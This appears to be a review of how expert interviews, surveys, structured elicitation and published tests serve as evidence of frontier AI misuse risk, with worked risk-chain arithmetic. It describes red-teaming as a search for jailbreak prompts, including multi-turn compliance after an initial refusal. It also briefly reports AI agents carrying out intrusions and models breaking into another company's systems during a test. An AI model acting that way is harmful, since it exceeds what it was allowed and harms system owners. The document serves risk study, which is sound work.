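# Expert elicitation and published evaluations as evidence of frontier AI misuse risk

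## What is misuse risk, and what evidence bears on it?

Misuse risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from people who deliberately use an AI model to cause it. It excludes accidents, where a model fails a user who meant no harm, and damage done by an AI system that nobody wanted. A frontier model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Because a general-purpose model handles many kinds of work, the skill that helps a programmer find a flaw in her own code can also help someone look for flaws in other people's.

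Most attention to misuse risk goes to offensive cyber operations and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the safety policies of twelve frontier developers and reports that nearly all such policies set triggers for both. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because, even after testing, they could not exclude that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They add that substantial uncertainty remains about how far AI raises the overall level of biological and chemical risk.

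### Uplift, marginal risk and the baseline

Uplift is how much better an actor does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools already available. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the model available minus the expected harm without it, so it also depends on whether people would use the model to cause harm. If a model gave large uplift to ten thousand chemistry students, none of whom would ever hurt anyone, the marginal risk from those students would be zero.

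People in the field use these terms loosely. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from the company's own platform, uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, which is closer to marginal risk.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out an early procedure for estimating the marginal risk of models that anyone can download. The analyst first names the threat, then establishes how much of that harm already happens and which defences already exist, and only then looks for evidence that the models add to the risk. The order matters because an analyst who starts from the model will find plenty of alarming output, some of which duplicates what criminals already have, and some of which protections in email services and operating systems already deal with.

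A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. Bengio and colleagues compare a model with existing models and other technologies. These baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose five developers release equally capable models over a year. Each model adds a good deal of risk compared with a world without AI, but only the first does compared with the tools already available when it is released. The other four developers can truthfully report that their models added almost no risk. Comparing with existing tools suits a decision about a single release, while comparing with no AI suits a question about AI's overall effect on crime. A claim of low marginal risk means little until its author names the baseline,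 and Zhang notes that it is often hard to establish one that different evaluators can share.

### From capability to harm

One study found that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Bengio and colleagues cite the result but decline to treat it as a measure of risk. Very few people want to make a biological weapon, and those who do must also acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Some experts argue that these barriers still pose serious difficulties for novices. The test score doesn't show whether good troubleshooting advice would remove the obstacle that has stopped most would-be attackers, which would raise the risk sharply, or whether most of them fail long before they have a protocol to troubleshoot.

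Murray and colleagues make this a general complaint about the safety frameworks of AI companies. Those frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, and capabilities are only the source of the risk; the behaviour of attackers, the choice of target and the path from attempt to injury all drop out. Their remedy is a risk model, meaning a chain of quantities and probabilities that leads from an actor's attempt to a measured harm. In its simplest form the chain has four links:

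*expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

In a hypothetical example, 100 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million in losses. That gives an expected 20 successful attacks and $20 million of harm a year. A new model then attracts 20 more groups, raises each group's attempts from four to five, and raises the chance of success from 5% to 6%. Expected harm is now 120 × 5 × 0.06 × $1 million, or $36 million a year, so the marginal risk is $16 million. No factor rose by more than 25%, but expected harm rose by 80% because the factors multiply. The same arithmetic can also give less reason for alarm, since a model that doubles the chance of success adds no expected harm if nobody makes attempts.

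An expected value also doesn't show whether harm comes from frequent small losses or rare large ones. An expected loss of twenty million dollars a year could mean twenty losses of a million each year, or a billion-dollar disaster once in fifty years, and most governments would treat those very differently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper that applies the method to cyberattacks, gives its results as an uncertainty range around expected annual harm, so readers learn little from them about the worst years.

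A test of the model bears most directly on the probability of success. If the model can write working malware or correct a failed experiment, an attacker who has the model is more likely to get past that step. But success also depends on the defender, whom the test leaves out. Murray and colleagues therefore ask their experts which defences a better model would overcome and which would hold however capable the model became.

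Tests provide some evidence about the number of attempts. A model that does in an hour what took a criminal a week makes more attempts possible. But faster work changes little if he was held back by fear of arrest or the difficulty of laundering the proceeds.

Model tests provide little evidence about the number of actors, which depends on motive, law enforcement and how many people who have never attempted misuse would start if it became easier. Police, intelligence analysts and people who study terrorism know more about these factors. Harm per success depends largely on victims and institutions, such as whether a hospital keeps usable backups or how soon a health authority notices an outbreak. AI can still change it at the margin, for example by affecting the size of the ransom an attacker can extract.

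### Expert judgement and test results

The links differ so much that the evidence for them comes from different sources. One is expert elicitation, which uses a planned procedure to collect the judgements of people who know the field, as words or numbers. Interviews let practitioners explain how attacks unfold and where attackers get stuck. Opinion surveys put the same questions to many more people and show how far their views differ, but capture less of the reasoning. Structured panels collect numerical estimates from a small group under fixed rules, usually with a chance to discuss and revise them, and then combine the answers.

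The rest of the evidence is published test results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored by a fixed rule, that researchers use to compare models. A related kind of test has the model attempt a multi-step attack in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where it can do so safely. In red-teaming, skilled people or automated systems probe a model for harmful abilities or weak safeguards, adapting their approach to what they find. A human uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not, on the same task. Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming and uplift trials the most comprehensive of these methods, but also expensive, specific to one model and soon out of date. They base their own estimates on benchmarks, largely because benchmarks are cheap and apply to many systems.

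In this field, "elicitation" can also mean capability elicitation, which is getting an AI model to perform as well as it can during a test. The developer G42 lists its techniques as prompt engineering (careful wording of the request), fine-tuning (further training for the purpose) and the use of software tools, and says the aim is to avoid underestimating the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded assessment of company policies, gives that passage half marks because G42 does not show that its effort would match a real attacker's. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outside groups added supporting software to some models and got more cyber capability out of them than testing before release had measured.

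A published score therefore rests on choices about how hard to push the model and what its performance implies for the world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports document both the procedure for eliciting performance and the assumptions that connect observed behaviour to risk.

Expert judgement and test results overlap considerably as evidence. PhD-level virologists wrote the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting that Zhang describes. Specialists also staff the red teams, and Zhang warns that the results are sensitive to which specialists take part and what resources they have. Experts then interpret the scores. The companion paper on cyberattacks relies on expert elicitation to turn "imperfect capability proxies" into estimates for the links of the chain. Experts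 are also in short supply. The cyberattack study consulted human experts on the effect of AI for only one of its risk models, and used language models to simulate the panel for the others.

This overlap makes agreement between benchmarks and expert panels weaker evidence. If virologists generally overrate laboratory troubleshooting as the obstacle to an attack, they will write benchmarks about troubleshooting and, as panellists, treat high scores on those benchmarks as a sign of danger. The benchmarks and the panel will then agree because both reflect the same mistake. A panellist who has read the latest scores is also no longer giving an opinion independent of them.

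### Incident reports as a check

Expert panels and pre-release tests do not measure actual harm. Incident reports and threat-intelligence reports come closer, because in them security firms, governments and AI developers describe real operations they have detected. These reports are a third kind of evidence that can be used to check the other two. For example, Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly loss figures show no change, its builders should review it. In biology the check is cruder, because the lack of biological attacks in recent years does little more than put an upper limit on how large the realised risk can have been.

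The main difficulty with such reports is attributing trends to AI. Most of what is known about attackers' adoption of AI comes from these sources, but Bengio and colleagues write that they "rarely allow for confident attribution", since AI assistance or something unrelated may have caused any trend. For example, the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7%, but Bengio and colleagues judge that AI's part in that rise was limited and probably secondary to other causes. In other cases, recorded attacks may increase simply because detection has improved.

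A different attribution problem is identifying the attacker. Investigators have long used the skill shown in an attack to infer something about who was behind it. The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*, an account of Anthropic's report, points out that this inference weakens once a person of modest skill can run a sophisticated operation with AI tools. That matters for the risk chain because the number of capable actors is one of the things investigators want to know.

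Selection also limits this evidence. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases from the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it warns that they "aren't typical misuse". A developer can see only what happens on its own platform. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave no record with any developer.

Incident reports can still show that something is possible. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems in real cyberattacks were doing technical subtasks under human direction. By September, according to The Indian Express, AI agents were carrying out reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft in most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting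 to autonomous frameworks of several agents. An expert who had called such operations impossible would have to change her mind, but one who had estimated their share of all attacks would learn much less, because Anthropic chose the operations in its report for their novelty. Murray and colleagues consider AI incident reports too scarce, for now, to support robust quantitative analysis, and they doubt that reports about older models reveal much about new ones.

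### Misuse of a model and theft of its weights

Misuse means using a model to do harm, often through the developer's own service. Weight theft means taking a copy of the numbers a model acquires in training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it. People call both "model security" questions, but the glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates them. There, an AI system's safety covers harm through malicious misuse, and its security covers resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. Grouping the two problems makes some sense because both involve a human adversary who adapts to the defences, and theft can lead straight to misuse, since a stolen copy runs without the developer's filters, monitoring or power to close an account.

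However, the people who would misuse a model tend to be different from those who would steal its weights. Zhang summarises a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that sorts potential weight thieves into five tiers, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most cyber-capable institutions. The second tier is typically one person with security skills, a few weeks and up to $10,000. The third consists of criminal syndicates and insiders. In a passage of its safety framework that Zhang reproduces, Google DeepMind argues that the actors who would gain most from a model's help with weapons of mass destruction have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a serious threat to the weights at the level of the third tier.

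A trial in which novices do better at biology with a model's help is evidence about misuse, but not about whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the model's weights. Assessing that requires examining the company's networks and staff. In the risk chain, theft gives more actors access to the model and leaves fewer safeguards between them and success. When a developer publishes the weights, theft is no longer a concern, but the developer has to settle the question of misuse before release because it cannot recall the model afterwards.

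## How are practitioners interviewed and surveyed, and what can their answers support?

Practitioners leave much of what they know about attacks and tests unwritten, so researchers have to ask them in interviews or opinion surveys. The results depend heavily on who agrees to take part, and "practitioner" can mean anyone from a retired general to a high-school student.

### How an interview study works

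Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful output from a language model. To find participants, they searched public sites where researchers share datasets, papers and code, and kept people who had done red-teaming on ordinary text. They excluded work centred on security exploits or code generation, so the study offers almost no evidence on whether models help with cyberattacks. The search also favoured people who publish, so it would probably have missed, for example, a biologist who tests models for a company under a confidentiality agreement.

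The search produced 107 candidates. The researchers ranked them by downloads, citations and similar signs of influence, then invited 76, starting at the top. Twenty-two accepted. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted, compared with 19 of the other 60. As a result, 17 of the 22 participants were students (15 doctoral students, one undergraduate and one high-school student). The study is still useful because other researchers download and cite datasets like the ones these participants work on, but this sample makes it a much better guide to academic red-teaming than to what companies do before a release.

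Each interview took 40 to 60 minutes and was semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer had a list of topics but could skip questions, add new ones and follow up on interesting answers. The interviewers read each participant's published work beforehand and asked about particular decisions in it, because people tend to make their work sound tidier than it was when they describe it in general terms. They promised confidentiality, and the paper identifies speakers only by number. This makes it easier for people to be candid, especially about an employer, but it also means that readers can't check a quotation or ask the speaker what it meant.

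The researchers then coded the transcripts, attaching short labels to passages so that they could compare what different people said about the same thing. Two of them coded the first few interviews separately, compared their labels, merged them into one list and applied it to the rest, settling disagreements by discussion. They ended with 47 detailed codes under 21 broader ones. Coding makes it harder to base a paper on a few striking quotations, but the researchers' own interests can still influence the themes they find. Everyone on this team trained in human-computer interaction, and their main criticism is that red-teamers neglect users and social context. A team of weapons specialists might have drawn different themes from the same transcripts.

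Recruitment stopped at saturation, the point at which new interviews add little. Saturation applies only to the kinds of people a study has recruited. A first interview with someone who runs biological testing at a frontier developer could still have added a great deal, even though a sixteenth doctoral student might well have added nothing new.

### What red-teamers said about their tests

Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red-teaming as a search problem, where the aim is to find the prompts that make the model misbehave, out of far more than anyone can try. They usually measured success by the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. Nineteen tested single prompts and only three tested whole conversations, although participants pointed out that a model may refuse a direct request and then comply after several turns.

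Participants were also unsure what counted as a successful attack. One said that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, "aren't always as harmful as they seem". A model might answer a request for weapon instructions with something inaccurate or fictional, and researchers disagree about whether to count that as harmful. Another participant said that only professionals could judge whether an answer about poison gas was accurate, but none of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. A high success rate on datasets like these may therefore indicate weak safeguards but provide little evidence about uplift.

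Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, reached more people inside companies. They interviewed 17 people in China, whom they found first through social and professional networks and then through participants' referrals. Ten worked at technology companies, five were university researchers and two divided their time between university and government work. (The paper's breakdown by employer adds up to 15, apparently because it leaves out the first two interviews, which the researchers used to refine their questions.) More than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming.

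Their accounts suggest that employers can limit what a red team finds. Eleven participants said that red-teaming began only after the software had been built, when a serious finding would mean expensive rework. One said that his boss hinted, on the fifth day of a test, that the red team should let the defenders win. Another said that leaders ordered his team to stop after it exposed an architectural flaw in a weather-forecasting product. Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. They use "inertia" for conditions that discourage a thorough search, for example when red-teamers know the developers' defences so well that they keep looking in the same places. They use "mediocracy" for companies that do only enough to avoid trouble with regulators. One participant said that her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

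The study contributes to the evidence on misuse because a published red-team report that found little looks the same whether the model was robust or a manager told the team to go easy. Outsiders are unlikely to learn which unless someone on the team tells them. However, the study can't show how common such pressure is. People tend to recommend others who share their experiences, including their grievances, and "eleven of seventeen" describes only this group. The researchers also chose participants who worked on content that harms users, such as misinformation and bias. The study therefore doesn't show whether a laboratory testing for biological weapons would put the same pressure on its staff, although the incentive to avoid a late and costly discovery would be similar.

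### RAND's interviews on model weights

Interviews can also provide the basis for a framework. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concerns theft, so it bears on misuse only indirectly, but it explains unusually clearly how RAND turned interview answers into categories and scores. RAND interviewed 32 experts: six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

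With their help, the researchers first defined the five tiers of attacker described earlier, from amateurs to the most capable state operations. They then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of reaching the weights. A vector could qualify if public evidence showed that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to real cases for which the evidence wasn't public. This last rule mattered for a small number of advanced methods used by states.

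Next, the experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each tier of attacker. RAND showed them the provisional scores, collected corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. The published scores are rough averages of these opinions. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This was a sensible use of their time, but an expert who didn't comment on a score may have agreed with it or just lacked time. The interviews were also a primary source for the report's five security levels, each of which sets out the protections a company would need against a given tier of attacker.

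The report is now dated. Its scores record what experts thought in 2024, before AI agents were carrying out much of the work in the operations that Anthropic has since described. RAND has built on it in two later studies. The first, a report that RAND retitled in October 2025, combined expert interviews with case studies of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards. In the second, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They list 44 attack vectors and add five security levels, to be applied on top of those for weights. Their participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every tier. Ideas can leak in casual conversation, whereas copying frontier weights is easier to notice because the files are so large.

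### A survey of national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked a much broader set of questions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people, collected between April 30 and July 15, 2026. IST found respondents through its professional networks and then through snowball recruitment. It invited 350 people, offering each $150, and about 32% completed the survey. Sixteen answered in an interview instead of online. Among respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy.

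The Future of Life Institute, a charity that supported the project, also published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the published method suggests otherwise. Still, the partnership may have affected which topics the survey covered and who wanted to take part.

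The main results on misuse come from the Institute for Security and Technology's report *AI and the Future of National Security* and its online summary. Only respondents with relevant expertise answered the cyber and biological sections, so those percentages are based on fewer than 111 people.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top three AI threats to US national security | Adversarial misuse | 72% |
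| | Automated disinformation | 51% |
| Main shortfalls in defending against AI threats | Speed of response | 59% |
| | Legal and regulatory frameworks | 48% |
| Near-term effect of AI on cyber offence and defence | Favours attackers | 57% |
| AI-assisted discovery and use of software flaws | A critical risk | 52% |
| Does AI meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapon development? | Yes, already | 33% |
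| | It will within two to three years | 37% |
| | Unlikely ever to do so | 12% |

About 80 of IST's 111 respondents, or 72%, put misuse in their top three. If the respondents had been drawn at random from all American national security practitioners, that figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The people who didn't answer could matter far more. If none of the 239 people who didn't complete the survey would have put misuse in their top three, the share among all 350 would be 23%, and if all of them would have, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the margin of error doesn't account for differences between those who answered and those who didn't, even large ones. The 350 weren't randomly selected either, and IST itself warns that its sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue.

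Trade-fair surveys have the same problem, but worse. A company that sells AI security software might question 141 visitors to a security fair. Its sample would be larger than IST's, and its calculated margin of error would be slightly smaller, at about seven points. But it would have sampled whoever came to the fair and agreed to talk, many of them probably there to buy or sell security products. Nobody would know how many people had walked past. IST at least chose people for their experience, counted its invitations and published a list of the survey's weaknesses.

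A much bigger sample doesn't solve this. Darktrace, which sells AI security software, surveyed more than 1,500 security leaders in 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite two of its results, that 96% agreed AI makes defenders faster and that attackers were using AI to launch new kinds of attack in overwhelming numbers. Both may be true, but believing them would also encourage customers to buy Darktrace's products, so a careful reader would want confirmation from a source with nothing to sell.

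### What else can distort the answers

Wording is a problem even when the right people respond. The biological question uses "meaningfully" without defining how large a change that means. Suppose one respondent thinks AI has raised the yearly chance of a serious biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and another thinks it has gone from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100. Both could reasonably tick "yes, already", although the second respondent's estimated increase is 400 times larger. The categories in the list of threats also overlap. Automated disinformation is often a form of adversarial misuse, so a respondent worried about propaganda could have chosen either or both. IST also showed everyone the options in the same order, which can favour the ones near the top.

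Summarising the answers can also introduce errors. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, and the median estimate was 33%. IST's online summary misreports this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. If every respondent had put the probability at 33%, the median would be the same, but none of them would have thought the event more likely than not.

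Social pressure affects interviews more than it affects anonymous forms. IST acknowledges that the 16 people it interviewed may have given more considered or more acceptable answers than they would have given alone, though it doubts this changed the overall results much. In RAND's workshops, experts could correct each other's mistakes, but a junior specialist might have hesitated to contradict a senior official. Employees have another reason to be cautious, because colleagues may recognise them even if they are not named.

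Respondents may also have learned what they know from the same place. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the practitioners in IST's survey complained that the US government lacks independent ways to test frontier models and has to take developers' claims on faith. If so, many of their opinions about what models can do probably go back to the developers' own announcements. A hundred people who have read the same announcement are not a hundred separate witnesses. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

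*effective number of independent answers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the number of respondents and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With 111 respondents and a correlation of only 0.1, the average of their estimates is about as reliable as an average from nine independent people. Nobody has measured *r* for this group, so the nine is only an illustration, but a shared source can quickly remove much of the advantage of a large sample. This correlation matters only when a reader uses the answers as evidence about AI. If the question is what practitioners believe, a belief they all took from one source still counts as a belief of each of them.

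Opinions formed from the news also go out of date as the news changes. Those who answered IST's survey in May had not seen Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9. The survey closed on July 15, so no respondent could have read OpenAI's July 21 statement about models that broke into another company's systems during a test.

Classified knowledge raises a harder problem, because an intelligence officer may have excellent reasons for an answer and be unable to give any of them. RAND's rule of accepting a method on the word of several experts was a reasonable compromise. Requiring public evidence would have skewed its list towards attacks that someone had detected and chosen to publicise, which are unlikely to be the work of the most skilful states. But when several officials agree, an outsider can't tell whether they have independent evidence or have all read the same secret report.

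Finally, practitioners have interests in the answers they give. Fourteen of RAND's 32 interviewees worked for companies that would have to pay for the protections under discussion, while those from the security industry might hope to sell them. These interests are opposed, which helps, but there is no reason to think that they cancel out. Interested answers can still be sincere, because people who have spent a career on a threat usually believe that it matters and may have chosen the work partly for that reason.

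### What the answers can support

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the claim. A few credible witnesses are enough to show that something happens. If one red-teamer truthfully reports that a manager told him to let the defenders win, it happened at least once, and readers of red-team reports have reason to ask who the team answered to. Showing how often it happens requires a sample that represents a wider group. Showing how much harm results requires measurements or estimates of harm, which most opinion questions don't elicit.

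Interviews are good at identifying bottlenecks. In IST's survey, most of those who commented on biology accepted that AI can already design pathogens, but some insisted that production, dissemination and planning remained the real obstacles. Counting votes won't settle that disagreement. In a follow-up interview, researchers could ask which step of production defeats people, how they fail, and what a model would have to tell them to get them past it. One detailed answer can be more useful here than many ratings of concern, because someone could build a test around it.

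Practitioners who investigate break-ins can also describe how attackers behave, including which weaknesses they try first and what makes them give up. Respondents to IST's survey thought that AI would mainly make attacks on poorly defended systems faster, more numerous and easier to attempt, and that poor basic security was a bigger multiplier than new kinds of attack. That suggests testing models against ordinary, badly maintained networks as well as difficult ones. Investigators' knowledge comes from attacks that left traces, so they know much less about attackers nobody detected, and less still about people who considered an attack but never tried.

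Practitioners' answers can also reveal gaps in tests. The two studies of red-teamers found people testing one prompt at a time, judging chemistry without help from chemists and working from lists of banned words. A model's score would not reveal these faults. The studies don't show that every developer's tests have them, but an evaluator can check for each one.

Surveys are most reliable as evidence that informed people disagree. When IST's respondents estimated the chance of losing control of AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Even a biased sample can show that this disagreement exists, which gives policymakers reason to doubt any claim that national security experts have reached a consensus. Respondents also disagreed about biological weapons, and the 12% who thought AI was unlikely ever to raise the risk meaningfully had enough expertise to be included in the survey.

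These answers don't measure the size of a risk. For example, 70% of respondents expect AI to raise the risk of bioweapon development within three years, or think it already has. That figure can't go into the risk chain from the previous section, because it isn't a number of actors, a rate of attempts, a probability of success or an amount of harm. A larger majority wouldn't imply a larger risk either, since everyone might agree that AI causes a tiny increase, while only a few people notice an enormous one.

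Defenders of expert opinion reasonably reply that for some links in the chain there is no other evidence. The clearest case is the number of actors, since model tests reveal little about it and an ethical experiment to measure it is hard to imagine. An analyst who refuses to ask terrorism specialists still makes an assumption about that number, usually that it will stay the same, but makes it without expert help.

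The lack of better evidence is a good reason to keep asking practitioners, but it doesn't make their answers more accurate. A specialist who has studied dozens of failed plots can say a good deal about why they failed, and perhaps whether technical help would have changed the outcome. When the same specialist guesses how many new people would try, he goes well beyond anything he has observed, so his answer needs a wide range of uncertainty. Ordinary questionnaires don't collect such ranges well. When IST asked for the dates by which advanced AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, 17 of the 111 respondents gave dates in an impossible order, and two more seem to have filled in the boxes backwards.

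## How are expert judgements turned into probabilities?

A risk model needs a number for each step, and the quickest way to get one is to ask an expert. In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, participants gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that an engineered pandemic would drive humanity extinct by 2100. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses that figure as one of its rough estimates, but warns that the answers were probably "highly subjective and unreliable". The results were not adjusted for who chose to respond, and nobody had trained or tested the respondents in judging probabilities.

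Structured panels avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance who answers, how the question is worded, what panellists see of each other's answers, and how an analyst combines the answers.

### What goes wrong with an informal request

People tend to start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If an official asks a virologist whether the chance of a serious AI-assisted biological attack is ten per cent, that figure will probably pull her answer towards it, even if the official made it up. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, warns that experts can also anchor on background material, including irrelevant quantities in it. It recommends holding that material back until the panel has made its first estimates.

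The official's question is also ambiguous, like the survey question about whether AI "meaningfully" increases the risk of bioweapon development. Two experts who agree about the risks could answer 1% and 40% if the first is thinking of a mass-casualty attack this year and the second of any attack in the next twenty years.

If the virologist adds that she is 80% sure the true figure lies within some range, her range will probably be too narrow. This overconfidence is a form of poor calibration, meaning that her stated confidence doesn't match how often she is right. If she were well calibrated, her 80% ranges would contain the truth about eight times in ten.

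Asking experts in a meeting adds another problem, deference to senior people, which may also have affected RAND's workshops. If the head of department says 5% first, the official may leave with six similar answers, most of them repeating that one.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get a group's opinion without having the group meet. An earlier project there had sought the best way to combine the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which anyone could check within a day. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described an experiment in which experts answered a series of detailed questionnaires and received controlled feedback in between. The aim was the most reliable consensus the group could reach.

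Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three basic features of the Delphi method. Panellists may see each other's opinions but never learn whose they are. They get feedback between rounds, usually as a statistical summary. The group's answer is a statistic, such as a median, so the panel doesn't have to negotiate wording.

In a typical study, each expert reads the same briefing and privately sends the facilitator an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates, including the arguments for unusually high and low ones. The experts then answer again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the facilitator invites anyone whose estimate falls outside the interquartile range, which contains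 the middle half of the answers, to defend or reconsider it.

Suppose twelve specialists estimate how many of 100 attempted break-ins at small hospitals would succeed. Half of the answers lie between 10 and 30, but one is 70. The specialist who gave it explains that she was picturing hospitals with no security staff. Some of the others hadn't considered those hospitals and raise their estimates. Others point out that the question was about small hospitals in general, and she lowers hers. These changes improve the estimates without anyone having to contradict a senior colleague in public.

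Dalkey reports that in most cases a wide initial spread of answers narrowed with each round. This improves the estimate only if the answers move towards the truth. A panel can also converge because dissenters get tired of explaining themselves, and the interquartile rule makes this more likely because it requires people with unusual views to justify them. An expert who agrees with the majority for a bad reason may never have to defend that reason.

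Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, went much further. He judged the method by the standards of the time for social experiments, test design and sampling, and concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He would have kept it only as an informal way to generate ideas. He objected partly because evidence was missing, and a natural way to supply it is to run panels on questions whose answers researchers can check.

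### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi procedure that grew out of Australian government requests for better judgements about biosecurity. Its developers later refined it in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. The letters stand for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate", but panellists estimate both before and after the discussion. Murray and colleagues use the protocol to estimate the links in their cyberattack models.

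Preparation takes two weeks to four months. The organisers write the questions, specifying time, place and units, and at least two subject specialists check the wording. The organisers then recruit 10 to 20 people. The only expertise Hemming and colleagues require is the ability to understand the questions, and they put much more effort into making the group diverse. The organisers explain the procedure at an opening meeting. Between that meeting and the discussion, panellists may consult anyone except each other.

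In the first round, each panellist investigates the questions and submits private estimates. The analyst looks for obvious slips, such as a percentage in a box meant for a proportion, and checks them with the person who made them. Panellists then receive graphs of everyone's answers under code names, along with the group average. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true figure that high or low. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and panellists don't have to agree. They then make a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these final answers mathematically.

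In one example from the guide, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, on one part of Australia's Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the first-round best guesses were 0.5 or lower, but the exception was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14.

#### The four-step question

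Panellists who estimate a quantity answer four questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest, from 50% to 100%?

Experts give their best guess third because people who give it first tend to anchor on it and choose lowest and highest values too close to it. Asking for "plausible" values discourages useless limits such as 0% and 100%. Hemming and colleagues also cite evidence that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when an analyst sets it, for example at 80%.

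The drawback is that the ranges aren't comparable. One panellist may be 60% sure of hers and another 95% sure of his. The analyst therefore rescales them to a common level, usually 80% or 90%:

*lower = B − (B − L) × S/C*

*upper = B + (U − B) × S/C*

Here *B* is the best guess, *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest values, *C* is the panellist's stated confidence and *S* is the common level. Suppose a panellist thinks that 35% of attempted break-ins at small hospitals would succeed, gives a range of 28% to 50%, and states 70% confidence in that range. If the common level is 80%, *S/C* is 80/70, or about 1.14. The lower end becomes 35 − 7 × 1.14, which is 27%, and the upper end becomes 35 + 15 × 1.14, or about 52%, while the best guess stays at 35%. If the formula produces an impossible value, such as a negative percentage, the analyst replaces it with the nearest possible one.

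The formula is easy to explain, but it probably widens the ranges too little. If a panellist's uncertainty followed a bell curve, her 80% range would be about 24% wider than her 70% range, but the formula makes it only 14% wider. Hemming and colleagues reply that the rescaled ranges are mainly meant to help the discussion, that more complicated methods make little difference to the graphs, and that anyone who dislikes her new range can change it in the second round. That defence is reasonable for estimates about starfish, but most of the expected harm from a catastrophe may come from the far end of the range. An analyst who uses these figures in a risk model should therefore test whether a wider range changes the answer.

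The four steps also don't suit the probability of a single event. A panellist who puts the chance of an attack next year at 2% would have to say how confident she was in her degree of belief, which most people find baffling. So the protocol drops the fourth step for these questions and keeps the lowest, highest and best estimates.

#### A test of the protocol

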